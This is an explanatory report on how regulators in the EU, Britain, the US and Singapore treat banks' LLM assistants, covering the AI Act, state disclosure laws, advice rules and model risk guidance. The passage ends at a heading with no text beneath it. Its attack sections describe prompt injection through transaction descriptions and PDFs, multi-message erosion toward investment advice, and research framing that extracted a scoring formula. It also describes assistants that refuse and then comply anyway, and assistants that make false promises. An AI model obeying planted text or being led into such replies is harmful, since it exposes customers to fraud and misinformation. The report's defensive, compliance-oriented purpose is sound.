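# What Financial Regulators Require When Banks Deploy Conversational AI

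## Bank assistants, how they are attacked, and the kinds of rule that apply

Conversational AI in banking is software that lets customers write or speak to a bank in ordinary language and get a reply without waiting for an employee. Banks have offered simple versions for about a decade. The early ones were rule-based, as are many still in use. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a research report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes these as programs that follow a decision tree or look for keywords, then return one of a limited set of preset replies. Newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text, produces replies word by word and takes instructions in ordinary language.

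The change is large for a regulator because someone at the bank wrote every sentence a rule-based chatbot can produce, while an LLM composes new sentences, usually with no employee reading them before the customer does. Michael Hsu, who ran the main US regulator of national banks as Acting Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that because anyone can instruct an LLM in plain words, anyone can also try to tell it to break its rules, or hide instructions in a document that it will read.

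### The parts of an assistant

The assistant is the whole customer-facing system, made up of the LLM and its instructions, data sources, tools and filters.

Suppose a customer opens the bank's app and types, "Why did you charge me £12 last week?" Before the question reaches the LLM, the bank's software puts standing instructions in front of it. These accompany every conversation and might, for instance, restrict the LLM to discussing this bank's products and forbid it to recommend investments. The software also searches the bank's documents for relevant passages, in this case the fee schedule, and adds those. The LLM may then call a tool, which is a program it can start by writing a request in a fixed format. A tool might return the customer's recent transactions or cancel a standing order. Whatever the tool returns is added to the rest of the text, and the LLM uses all of it to write its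 answer.

The bank's instructions, the customer's question, the fee schedule and a payment reference typed by a stranger all reach the LLM as one stream of words. The model has no fully reliable way to tell which words carry the bank's authority, and many attacks exploit this.

The remaining part is the guardrails, used here in the engineering sense of filters or rules outside the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include staff training and governance committees. The handbook describes simple filters that search for particular phrases, scoring models that detect unwanted content, and second LLMs that check the first one's work. Input filters can reject or reword the customer's message, and output filters can have the answer rewritten, add a caveat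 or withhold the answer.

Standing instructions do not count as a guardrail in this sense, because they are only more text that the LLM may not follow. The strongest limits are in the bank's ordinary software. If the transaction tool returns records only for the customer who has logged in, nothing typed into the chat will make it return anyone else's.

### From answering questions to moving money

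This report uses three running examples that cover most of what banks deploy. An information assistant answers questions from public product pages without identifying the user. An account assistant also reads the logged-in customer's account. A payments assistant can also move money or change settings, which makes it agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.

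Banks already run the two more powerful kinds of assistant. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* that Trust Bank's chatbot answers customers' questions about their own card transactions, and that DBS and OCBC were launching chatbots too. In Britain, Starling Assistant, released on 20 March 2026, sets up savings goals and organises bill payments from a spoken or typed request (The Next Web, *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things*, 2026). It is opt-in, and according to The Paypers it can set up recurring transfers directly in the account, which goes further than the tools most British banks had deployed.

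There is decent data on the use of bank assistants in general, but little on the use of those built on LLMs. JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026) found that 28% of national bank and credit card app customers in the United States use a virtual assistant. The figure comes from studies that surveyed 18,028 customers between January and March 2026. (The often-repeated estimate that 37% of Americans had dealt with a bank's chatbot dates from 2022 and measured something different.) The best-known American example is Bank of America's Erica, which had 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025, according to Bank of America (2026). A more recent fact sheet from the bank gives nearly 200 million interactions a quarter, compared with an average of about 175 million in 2025. Erica dates from 2018, before banks put LLMs in front of customers,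 so its traffic shows how used people have become to asking a bank's software for help, but little about LLMs.

British data show more directly what firms allow the software to do. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority and published it on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of all responding firms, 86% used AI. Among the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Of those 105 firms, 16% used agents to automate customer communication, and 34% either did so or planned to within the coming year. No more than 9% had or expected agents for sensitive work such as initiating payments. The respondents include insurers and investment firms as well as banks, but the figures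 suggest that payments assistants are still rare.

Large American banks have set a similar limit on outside AI agents that customers use. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that such agents could view accounts but could not move money on their own.

### Ways to make an assistant fail

An adversarial conversational failure is a harmful reply or action that someone deliberately causes through what the assistant is told or given to read. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two very common techniques. A jailbreak is wording by a user that gets a model to break its own rules. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text the assistant reads, such as a document or a payment reference, and the assistant obeys them. People can also cause some failures without either technique, by patiently asking a few well-chosen questions.

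A customer can lead an information assistant into making a false promise. For example, the customer asks whether the bank ever waives its early repayment charge, and the assistant says it sometimes does in cases of hardship. The customer asks whether losing a job counts, and the assistant says it can. The customer then asks, "So you confirm I won't have to pay it?" The assistant confirms this, although the bank has no such policy, and the customer saves a screenshot.

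Disclosure of another person's data is mainly a danger once an assistant can reach customer records. For example, someone might ask an account assistant for a former spouse's balance, mentioning that they once held a joint account, and a badly built tool would fetch it. Assistants can also reveal the bank's own secrets. Corporate Compliance Insights described a test of LLMs set up as banking chatbots in which every model could be exploited, with attack success rates from 1% to over 64%. Testers obtained the weights in a credit scoring formula by framing a question as a researcher's inquiry. Some chatbots said they could not help and then supplied the information anyway, so a tester who only counted refusals would have recorded those replies as passes.

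Security firms have shown on real banking systems that an assistant can follow instructions planted in the text it reads. In Blue41's controlled demonstration on a European bank's assistant, the attacker put instructions in the description of a transaction. When the customer later asked a question, the assistant fetched the transaction, and the LLM treated the description as instructions. The assistant then showed the customer, inside the bank's own app, a fraudulent request to log in again. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) described a related weakness in a chatbot that could read customer data and trigger actions. Text planted in an uploaded PDF or a payment reference could compromise the customer's banking session when the customer simply asked for a list of the month's transactions. The bank quickly fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

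An assistant can take an unauthorized action only if it can do more than answer questions. Suppose a payments assistant is allowed to pay only people the customer has paid before, and a user writes that the branch has already approved a new payee. If the restriction exists only in the assistant's standing instructions, the assistant may well add the payee and send the money, but the attempt fails if the payment system itself enforces the restriction.

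Gradual erosion happens over many messages. Suppose a bank has told its assistant not to recommend investments. A customer asks what a bond fund is, then how people near retirement tend to divide their savings, then what an imaginary 60-year-old with £80,000 might do, and finally which of the bank's own funds that person would choose. A filter that checks one message at a time would flag none of these messages, yet by the twentieth the assistant has recommended a product. The categories overlap because erosion is a method of attack that can lead to a result such as a false promise, so one conversation can contain both.

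### Who attacks, and what counts as an ordinary mistake

The attacker may be a customer who has logged in properly and wants something the bank would not give, such as a refund, a favourable statement to use in a complaint, or the scoring formula. The bank knows who this person is and has a record of the conversation.

An impostor uses the customer's identity, perhaps with a stolen phone or password. The assistant may follow all its rules and still hand over the account, because it appears to be serving the right person. Checks at login, and fresh checks before a payment, therefore matter more than anything in the LLM. AI agents already strain those checks, since a customer's own agent, logging in with the customer's password, can look a lot like a thief's agent. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported two industry leaders' view that banks'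 fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

A third party who plants text doesn't need to open a chat. Sending a small payment with a carefully worded reference may be enough. The victim is then the customer, whose own messages contain only an innocent question. A bank that tests its assistant only by typing hostile messages into the chat box will miss this kind of attack.

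Most bad experiences with bank chatbots involve no attacker. The assistant quotes the wrong fee or sends a customer round in circles, which the CFPB calls a "doom loop". One customer complained to the bureau that two chat agents in turn had promised to get a dispute opened, but it had still not appeared 48 hours after the second promise. Another complained of expecting a late fee because the chat offered no way to reach a person. JD Power found in 2026 that satisfaction with virtual assistants still dropped sharply when customers tried to resolve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud.

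Whether a loss came from an ordinary error or an attack matters a great deal for testing, though it may hardly matter to the customer who lost the money. A bank can estimate its rate of ordinary errors by sampling ordinary conversations. It can't learn much about attacks this way, because attackers look for the worst case and repeat it once they find it. An assistant that goes wrong once in 10,000 normal chats might go wrong nearly every time for a person who knows the right wording.

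### Which rules bind a bank

Hsu's Systemic Risk Centre essay also helps to explain why no single rulebook covers an assistant. Banks manage the risks of models, software and third-party services under separate frameworks, and an assistant has features of all three. Consumer protection and data law also apply, so a compliance officer may have to work with a dozen documents of unequal force.

Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies issue regulations under powers that statutes give them. Both are legally binding, and a bank that breaches them can face penalties or, under some laws, claims by customers. Many apply to assistants without mentioning the technology, such as the American prohibition on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP).

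Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published view of sound practice. In September 2025, Hsu gave the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk management, SR 11-7, as an example of "supervisory expectations". The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), used the same phrase for the draft AI guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published in November 2025. Departing from guidance does not in itself breach a law or regulation, but banks rarely treat guidance as optional because the supervisor who wrote it also judges whether the bank is soundly run, and that judgement can have legal consequences.

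Agencies also publish handbooks and procedures that tell their examiners what to look at during an examination, which is a supervisor's periodic inspection of a bank. These documents create no new duty for the bank, but they are the best public clue to which records an examiner will ask for. Examinations are usually confidential, so when an examiner finds a serious weakness in one bank's assistant, other banks may never hear of it.

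Enforcement actions are hard to place in the ranking. An order binds the bank it names, sometimes more tightly than the general rule did, because it can require specific fixes and set deadlines. Other banks do not have to comply with it, but they read it closely as evidence of how the agency interprets a statute.

Practice papers and research are the least binding material. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, collects examples of good and poor practice. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* covers two Singaporean publications of March 2026: a risk management toolkit from MAS and a guardrails handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore. The handbook's cover is dated May 2025. The association says its risk framework is not meant to be prescriptive. The CFPB's chatbot report also belongs in this group. It creates no obligations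 itself, but it says chatbots must comply with consumer laws, which are binding.

The number of authorities a bank must deal with depends on where it operates. In Singapore, MAS covers both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. In the United States, a large national bank's assistant can concern both the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for its risk controls, and the CFPB, for what it tells customers.

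| Place | Authority | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Charters and supervises national banks |
| United States | Federal Reserve | Supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members |
| United States | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
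| United States | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Writes and enforces federal consumer finance rules |
| United States | Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) | Sets common examination standards for the federal agencies |
| United States | State banking departments | Charter and supervise state banks, alongside a federal agency |
| European Union | European Central Bank (ECB) | Directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area |
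| European Union | European Banking Authority (EBA) | Drafts technical standards and issues guidelines for banks across the EU |
| Britain | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Supervises the soundness of banks, as part of the Bank of England |
| Britain | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Acts as central bank and as regulator of the whole financial sector |
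| Hong Kong | Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | Supervises banks and maintains currency stability |
| Canada | Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) | Supervises the soundness of federally regulated banks |
| Canada | Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) | Enforces consumer protection rules for those banks |

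## Working out which laws an assistant triggers

A bank can find most of the laws that apply to an assistant by answering five questions, in this order:

1. What may it say? Facts about products bring in little beyond general consumer law, but a suggestion about what to buy may be regulated advice.
2. What data can it see? Access to customer records brings in privacy law, such as the EU's GDPR, and makes it more likely that a suggestion counts as personal advice.
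3. What can it do? Moving money brings in payments law. Helping to decide who gets credit brings in the strictest duties of the EU's AI Act and, in the United States, fair-lending law.
4. Whom does it serve? Many of the rules protect only individuals, so an assistant for company treasurers triggers fewer of them.
5. Where are those people? The customer's location often matters more than the bank's. The AI Act reaches a bank outside the EU if people in the EU use what its assistant produces.

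The bank should go through the questions again whenever it gives the assistant a new tool. Connecting an information assistant to a loan application form can change the answers to several questions at once, even though the LLM is the same. This review is separate from the risk tiers that the OCC uses for banks' models.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, and mainly requires transparency from other systems that deal with people. Only the transparency rules normally apply to a customer-service assistant. Article 50 requires the provider to design the assistant so that people learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

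The law firm William Fry reads the European Commission's guidelines as confirming that a generative system built on a general-purpose model must mark its output, in addition to the label on the chat window. The mark must be machine-readable so that software can detect AI-generated text. The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act Update*, expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. By 5 November, the guidelines were on its website in every official EU language except Romanian.

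The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. High-risk duties had been due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. As of 5 December 2026, the timetable is as follows.

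| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses, and a duty to train staff in AI, which the omnibus softened to "measures to support" their AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including disclosure by chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
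| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already in service before the new duties take effect for it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Banks replace the LLM inside an assistant fairly often, and it is unclear whether that alone would count as a significant change.

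### What makes an assistant high-risk

Annex III classifies evaluating an individual's creditworthiness or establishing a credit score as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples. An assistant that explains the terms on a loan application is not high-risk. An assistant that tells applicants how particular answers might affect their chances is also not high-risk, as long as it takes no part in the real assessment. A system that scores people on income and payment history is high-risk, even if an employee approves the result.

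Under the draft, a bank can't avoid the high-risk category by having the assistant collect information while a separate model does the scoring. The draft treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it applies this principle to agentic AI by name. An account assistant that interviews an applicant and sends a summary to the scoring model would therefore probably be high-risk.

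The type of credit also matters. Ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and card limits count, while premium credit cards, travel loans and lending to companies do not. These categories could still change because the guidelines are not final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

Classification under the AI Act depends on the purpose the provider intends, so a customer cannot make an assistant high-risk by tricking it into giving an opinion on someone's credit. Classification is also a poor guide to how much damage an attack could do. Annex III's exhaustive list of high-risk uses does not include moving money, so a payments assistant that could empty an account may have the same AI Act duties as one that only gives opening hours. Payments and security law have to address the additional risk.

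Emotion recognition is also on the list, and banks could more easily overlook it. The Act's definition covers only systems that use biometric data, so a voice assistant that detects anger in a caller's tone may be high-risk, while one that infers anger from typed words is not.

### When the bank becomes the provider

The Act calls a company a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A company that only uses a system is a deployer. A bank that rents a finished chatbot under the supplier's name is normally a deployer. But a bank that builds an assistant around a bought LLM and launches it under its own brand is probably the assistant's provider, in which case the bank has the duty to disclose.

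Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that buys a customer-service chatbot and then uses it to assess loan applicants would owe the provider's duties from December 2027. These include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and protection against attacks.

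In such a case, the omnibus requires the original supplier to hand over documentation, tell the bank about known failure modes and give it technical access for testing. However, the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably put that in their terms. According to DLA Piper (2026), such a clause may not keep the supplier's own product out of the high-risk category if the supplier markets it for high-risk uses.

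A bank that fine-tunes a bought LLM, meaning it trains the model further on its own examples, can become the provider of the modified model. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, a threshold few banks will come near.

### What the makers of the largest models must test

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their makers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

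This testing covers society-wide dangers, such as help with building weapons. It need not show whether the model will promise to waive a mortgage charge when a customer presses it. The model's developer has also never seen the bank's tools, instructions or documents, so its test results are poor evidence that the bank's assistant is safe.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so duties to disclose AI come mostly from the states. Utah's law has applied since May 2024. As amended in 2025, it requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this when the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions, which can include personalised financial advice. The law is due to expire in July 2027.

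Maine's law, in force since September 2025, prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives clear notice. California's 2019 bot law is narrower and applies only to someone who means to deceive people about a bot's identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

A clear notice throughout every conversation should satisfy all three. The bank's app should display it, because a user's prompts can lead an LLM to generate a false claim that it is a person.

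Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists its main themes as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The law extends to financial services, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), so a bank should check any assistant that influences lending. An assistant that only explains fees should fall outside the law.

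California's privacy regulator has similar rules on automated decisions, including lending decisions, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules will affect banks less than this suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law.

Federal lawmakers and the Trump administration have tried several times to override state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported one Republican attempt in November 2025, and President Trump signed an executive order against such laws the following month. The Justice Department later joined the lawsuit against Colorado's original act, according to the consultancy Enterprise DNA. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to suspend some state laws for three years. According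 to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill applies to laws "targeting the development of AI models", which does not obviously include a rule that banks tell customers they are talking to a machine.

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers in November. That probably makes a sweeping override harder to pass, so banks should plan on the state laws applying. National banks can argue that federal banking law displaces state rules that significantly interfere with their powers, but a requirement to display a one-line AI notice would hardly interfere that much.

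### When a reply becomes regulated advice

A bank's obligations under the AI Act depend on what the system is for. Advice law, however, applies according to what the assistant actually tells the customer, so an instruction not to recommend investments gives the bank little protection if the assistant recommends one anyway.

In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in financial instruments, such as shares or funds. The recommendation must be presented as suitable for the customer or be based on the customer's circumstances. An assistant that says "Our bond fund charges 0.4% a year" is giving information, while one that says "With your savings and your age, the bond fund would suit you" is giving advice. The definition covers recommendations the customer asked for, so a bank cannot defend itself by showing that the customer coaxed the assistant into giving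 one.

A question about an imaginary 60-year-old with £80,000 is a harder case. If the assistant has data showing that the customer is also 60 and has £80,000, a regulator could reasonably treat the answer as being about the customer. This is less likely with an information assistant that has no data about the customer, though customers often type their age and savings into the chat.

Britain uses much the same test for FCA-authorised firms. Since April 2026 it has also had a regime for pensions and investments called targeted support. A firm with the right permission can group customers by shared characteristics and give each group a ready-made suggestion, if it reasonably expects this to leave them better off. An LLM is a poor fit for the regime because it tends to tailor its answer to everything the customer has said, which can turn a group suggestion into a personal recommendation. A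 safer design would have the LLM ask the questions while ordinary software picks the group and displays wording the firm has approved.

In the United States, the rules that apply depend partly on which company is speaking. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account. "Recommendation" has no exact definition, so regulators ask whether the customer could reasonably take the words as a call to action, which is more likely when they are tailored to that customer. Banks are largely exempt from registering as investment advisers, though a national bank that charges for investment advice is a fiduciary under the OCC's rules. It is harder to tell which rules apply when one assistant serves both a bank and its brokerage affiliate, because the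 same sentence may fall under the broker's rules.

Ordinary savings accounts are outside these investment rules, so an assistant can usually suggest one without giving investment advice. Britain and the EU regulate mortgage advice separately.

### The three assistants sorted

The table assumes a bank that serves individuals in the EU, Britain and the United States under its own brand.

| Question | Information assistant | Account assistant | Payments assistant |
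|---|---|---|---|
| What may it say? | Product facts. Advice rules apply if it suggests an investment to suit details the customer typed. | Comments on the customer's own money, so an investment suggestion easily becomes personal advice. | The same as the account assistant, plus confirmations of payments. |
| What data can it see? | Public pages and whatever people type. Privacy law applies to personal details in the chat. | Account records. Privacy law applies to every lookup. | Account records, payees and security settings. |
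| What can it do? | Reply only. Not high-risk under the AI Act. | Read records. High-risk if its output feeds a decision on personal credit, which also brings in Colorado's law from 2027. | Move money, which brings in payments law but does not make it high-risk. The account assistant's credit test also applies. |
| Whom does it serve? | Anyone, including people who are not customers. | Logged-in individuals. A version for companies only would avoid the AI Act's credit category. | Logged-in individuals, whom payments law protects more than it protects large companies. |
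| Where are they? | EU: disclosure and marking. US: state disclosure laws. Britain: FCA rules on promotions and advice. | The same, plus each place's privacy and credit law. | The same as the account assistant, plus each place's payments law. |

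## Model risk guidance and bank examinations in the United States

Besides identifying which laws apply to its AI assistant, a bank must show its supervisor that it has the assistant under control. American banks have long done this for statistical models through model risk management, which covers how they develop, validate, approve and monitor models whose errors could cause losses. For example, a credit model that underestimates defaults can lead a bank to make thousands of bad loans before anyone notices. Federal agencies issued guidance on model risk management in 2011 and rewrote it in April 2026, but the new version does not cover LLMs.

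### What the 2011 guidance expected

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks then relied on complex risk models that wrongly predicted how markets would behave under stress, and too few people inside the banks challenged them. SR 11-7 called for sound design, independent validation, continuing monitoring and "effective challenge", all of which are hard to apply to an LLM.

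Sound design meant that developers stated a model's purpose, explained the theory behind it, checked the data and documented everything clearly enough for an outsider to follow. A bank can do this for a model that estimates defaults from income, debts and payment history. But the bank did not build the LLM inside its assistant and usually can't inspect the training data. Even the LLM's developer can't explain a particular sentence the way a bank can explain a credit score. The bank can still document the parts it controls, such as the assistant's standing instructions, the documents it searches and the tools it uses.

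In independent validation, people who did not build the model check whether it works. One of their main methods is back-testing, which compares predictions with what later happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the validator can measure the error. An assistant's reply to "Can I get this fee back?" has no such outcome to compare it with, so someone has to judge whether it was right, and the LLM may answer the same question differently tomorrow. The validator can also test only a tiny sample of what the assistant will face, because customers can type anything, whereas a credit model takes a fixed set of inputs.

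Banks monitor a model to check that it keeps working as conditions change. Comparing predicted and actual defaults every quarter may be enough for a credit model. But an assistant can change overnight if the supplier updates the LLM or an employee edits a product page, and attackers can start sharing a new jailbreak at any time.

Effective challenge is critical review by people who know enough to find a model's weaknesses and have enough independence and influence to get them fixed. It suits an assistant better than back-testing does. An employee who spends a week trying to make the assistant promise refunds is doing something close to effective challenge. Even if the bank cannot change the LLM, it can respond to the weaknesses found by rewriting the instructions, removing a tool or delaying the launch. But SR 11-7 dealt mainly with models that were wrong or that staff used for the wrong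 purpose, and it offered little help with outsiders who try to make a model fail.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also covered methods that applied mathematical theories. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so an old decision-tree chatbot would not count as a model.

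The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI by name because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without this exclusion, an LLM arguably falls outside the definition, since it produces sentences and not estimates.

The guidance may still apply to other models connected to an excluded LLM. If an assistant passes a loan applicant's answers to a conventional credit scoring model, the guidance still covers the scoring model. It arguably also covers a guardrail that calculates the probability that a message is a jailbreak, provided the guardrail is an ordinary statistical classifier and not a second LLM.

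The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The April guidance does not apply to LLM assistants. For the models it does cover, the bulletin says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism normally means a finding by examiners that the bank must fix something. The OCC withdrew the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook at the same time.

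The agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future", seeking public comment on model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In May, the law firm Orrick (2026) described the request as still planned and noted that it might inform future supervisory expectations. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), which Quartz last updated on 3 July, also described it as planned. A bank should check the Federal Register for the request before assuming that the agencies' position has not changed since April. The request itself would create no duties, but its questions would show what the agencies are considering.

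### Whether the exclusion is relief or a gap

Banks had reason to welcome the exclusion. The American Bankers Association, their main trade group, said the new guidance made room for responsible innovation. The American Banker column criticizes the guidance overall but acknowledges that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to LLMs created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. A validation team that has to use a back-testing template for a chatbot may produce extensive documentation with very little evidence about whether the chatbot is safe.

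The column objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance limits. In agentic AI, one agent's output can become the next one's input, so a mistake may pass through several components that each look fine when tested alone. In a payments assistant, for example, one LLM might interpret the customer's request, another might check it against the bank's rules, and ordinary software might prepare the transfer. Testing each component separately would not show whether a planted instruction can get through all three.

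Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still deal with the risks of generative AI, especially because criminals target financial institutions so heavily. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that a group of attorneys general has asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried about the lack of new rules and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

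The exclusion spared banks from using a poor method to test LLMs, but the agencies did not offer a better one at the time.

The first American Banker column also makes a legal argument that seems too strong. It argues that guidance such as SR 11-7 carries full supervisory weight whatever its label, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. But the Act's definition determines which documents an agency must send to Congress, and meeting it does not make guidance binding on banks.

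### What still binds a bank

The agencies narrowed their guidance, but the underlying law has not changed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets them act against "unsafe or unsound" practices whatever technology is involved. An agency can order a bank to stop such a practice and repair the damage, and in serious cases it can impose a fine. Standards issued under the same Act call for internal controls and information systems that suit a bank's size and the risk of its activities. If a bank doesn't meet them, its supervisor can demand a plan to correct the problem.

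SR 26-2 does not change these powers. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, a blog post by the software vendor CIMCON, points out that supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. So a bank that let its assistant send money without any working limit could face an order, even though the model risk guidance does not cover the assistant.

Examiners would probably need to find a serious weakness in a chatbot before issuing a supervisory warning or pursuing enforcement. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported new standards for both, which the agencies said would focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. An incomplete record of a chatbot's tests looks like a documentation problem. Even a few hundred false promises about fees would hardly threaten a large bank's finances, though they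 might well break consumer law. A flaw that let thieves drain accounts through a payments assistant would be much easier to treat as a material risk, especially at a small bank.

The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to scrap these limits on examiners. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks.

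### What examiners ask

Examiners can ask about an assistant without any special rule on AI, and they already do. Tolomia summarises a Reuters report, based on three people with knowledge of the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination. CIMCON adds the FDIC to the list. Some of the questions come in writing and others in person. They include:

- what technical limits the bank has put on the AI's behaviour
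- how people review its work
- whether the bank has a "kill switch" that can disable the system, and who has the authority to step in
- what documented backup plan the bank has if the system fails
- whether the AI uses or draws conclusions from data it has no authority to touch
- whether AI suppliers and their subcontractors meet comparable standards, and how the bank would leave a compromised supplier

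For an account assistant, the main data question is whether the transaction tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. If the bank can only turn off a payments assistant entirely, staff may hesitate to do so during an attack, because every customer would lose the service. A separate kill switch for the payment tool would let the assistant keep answering questions.

The American Banker column suggests the harder question of whether the bank can name a specific person, rather than a committee, who is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

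Examiners are extending their existing tools for model risk, suppliers and consumer protection to AI, according to Tolomia. In practice, they therefore still apply ideas from model risk management to LLMs, even though the guidance excludes them. By mid-2026, the agencies had not required particular practices and were mostly gathering facts. In a May speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

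Because examinations are confidential, these accounts rely on unnamed people and give little idea of how closely examiners look at a customer-facing assistant. Tolomia lists lending, customer verification and sanctions screening as higher-risk functions, so a chatbot that explains fees may get only a few questions. But the pressure seems to be growing. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

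### The OCC's framework for examiners

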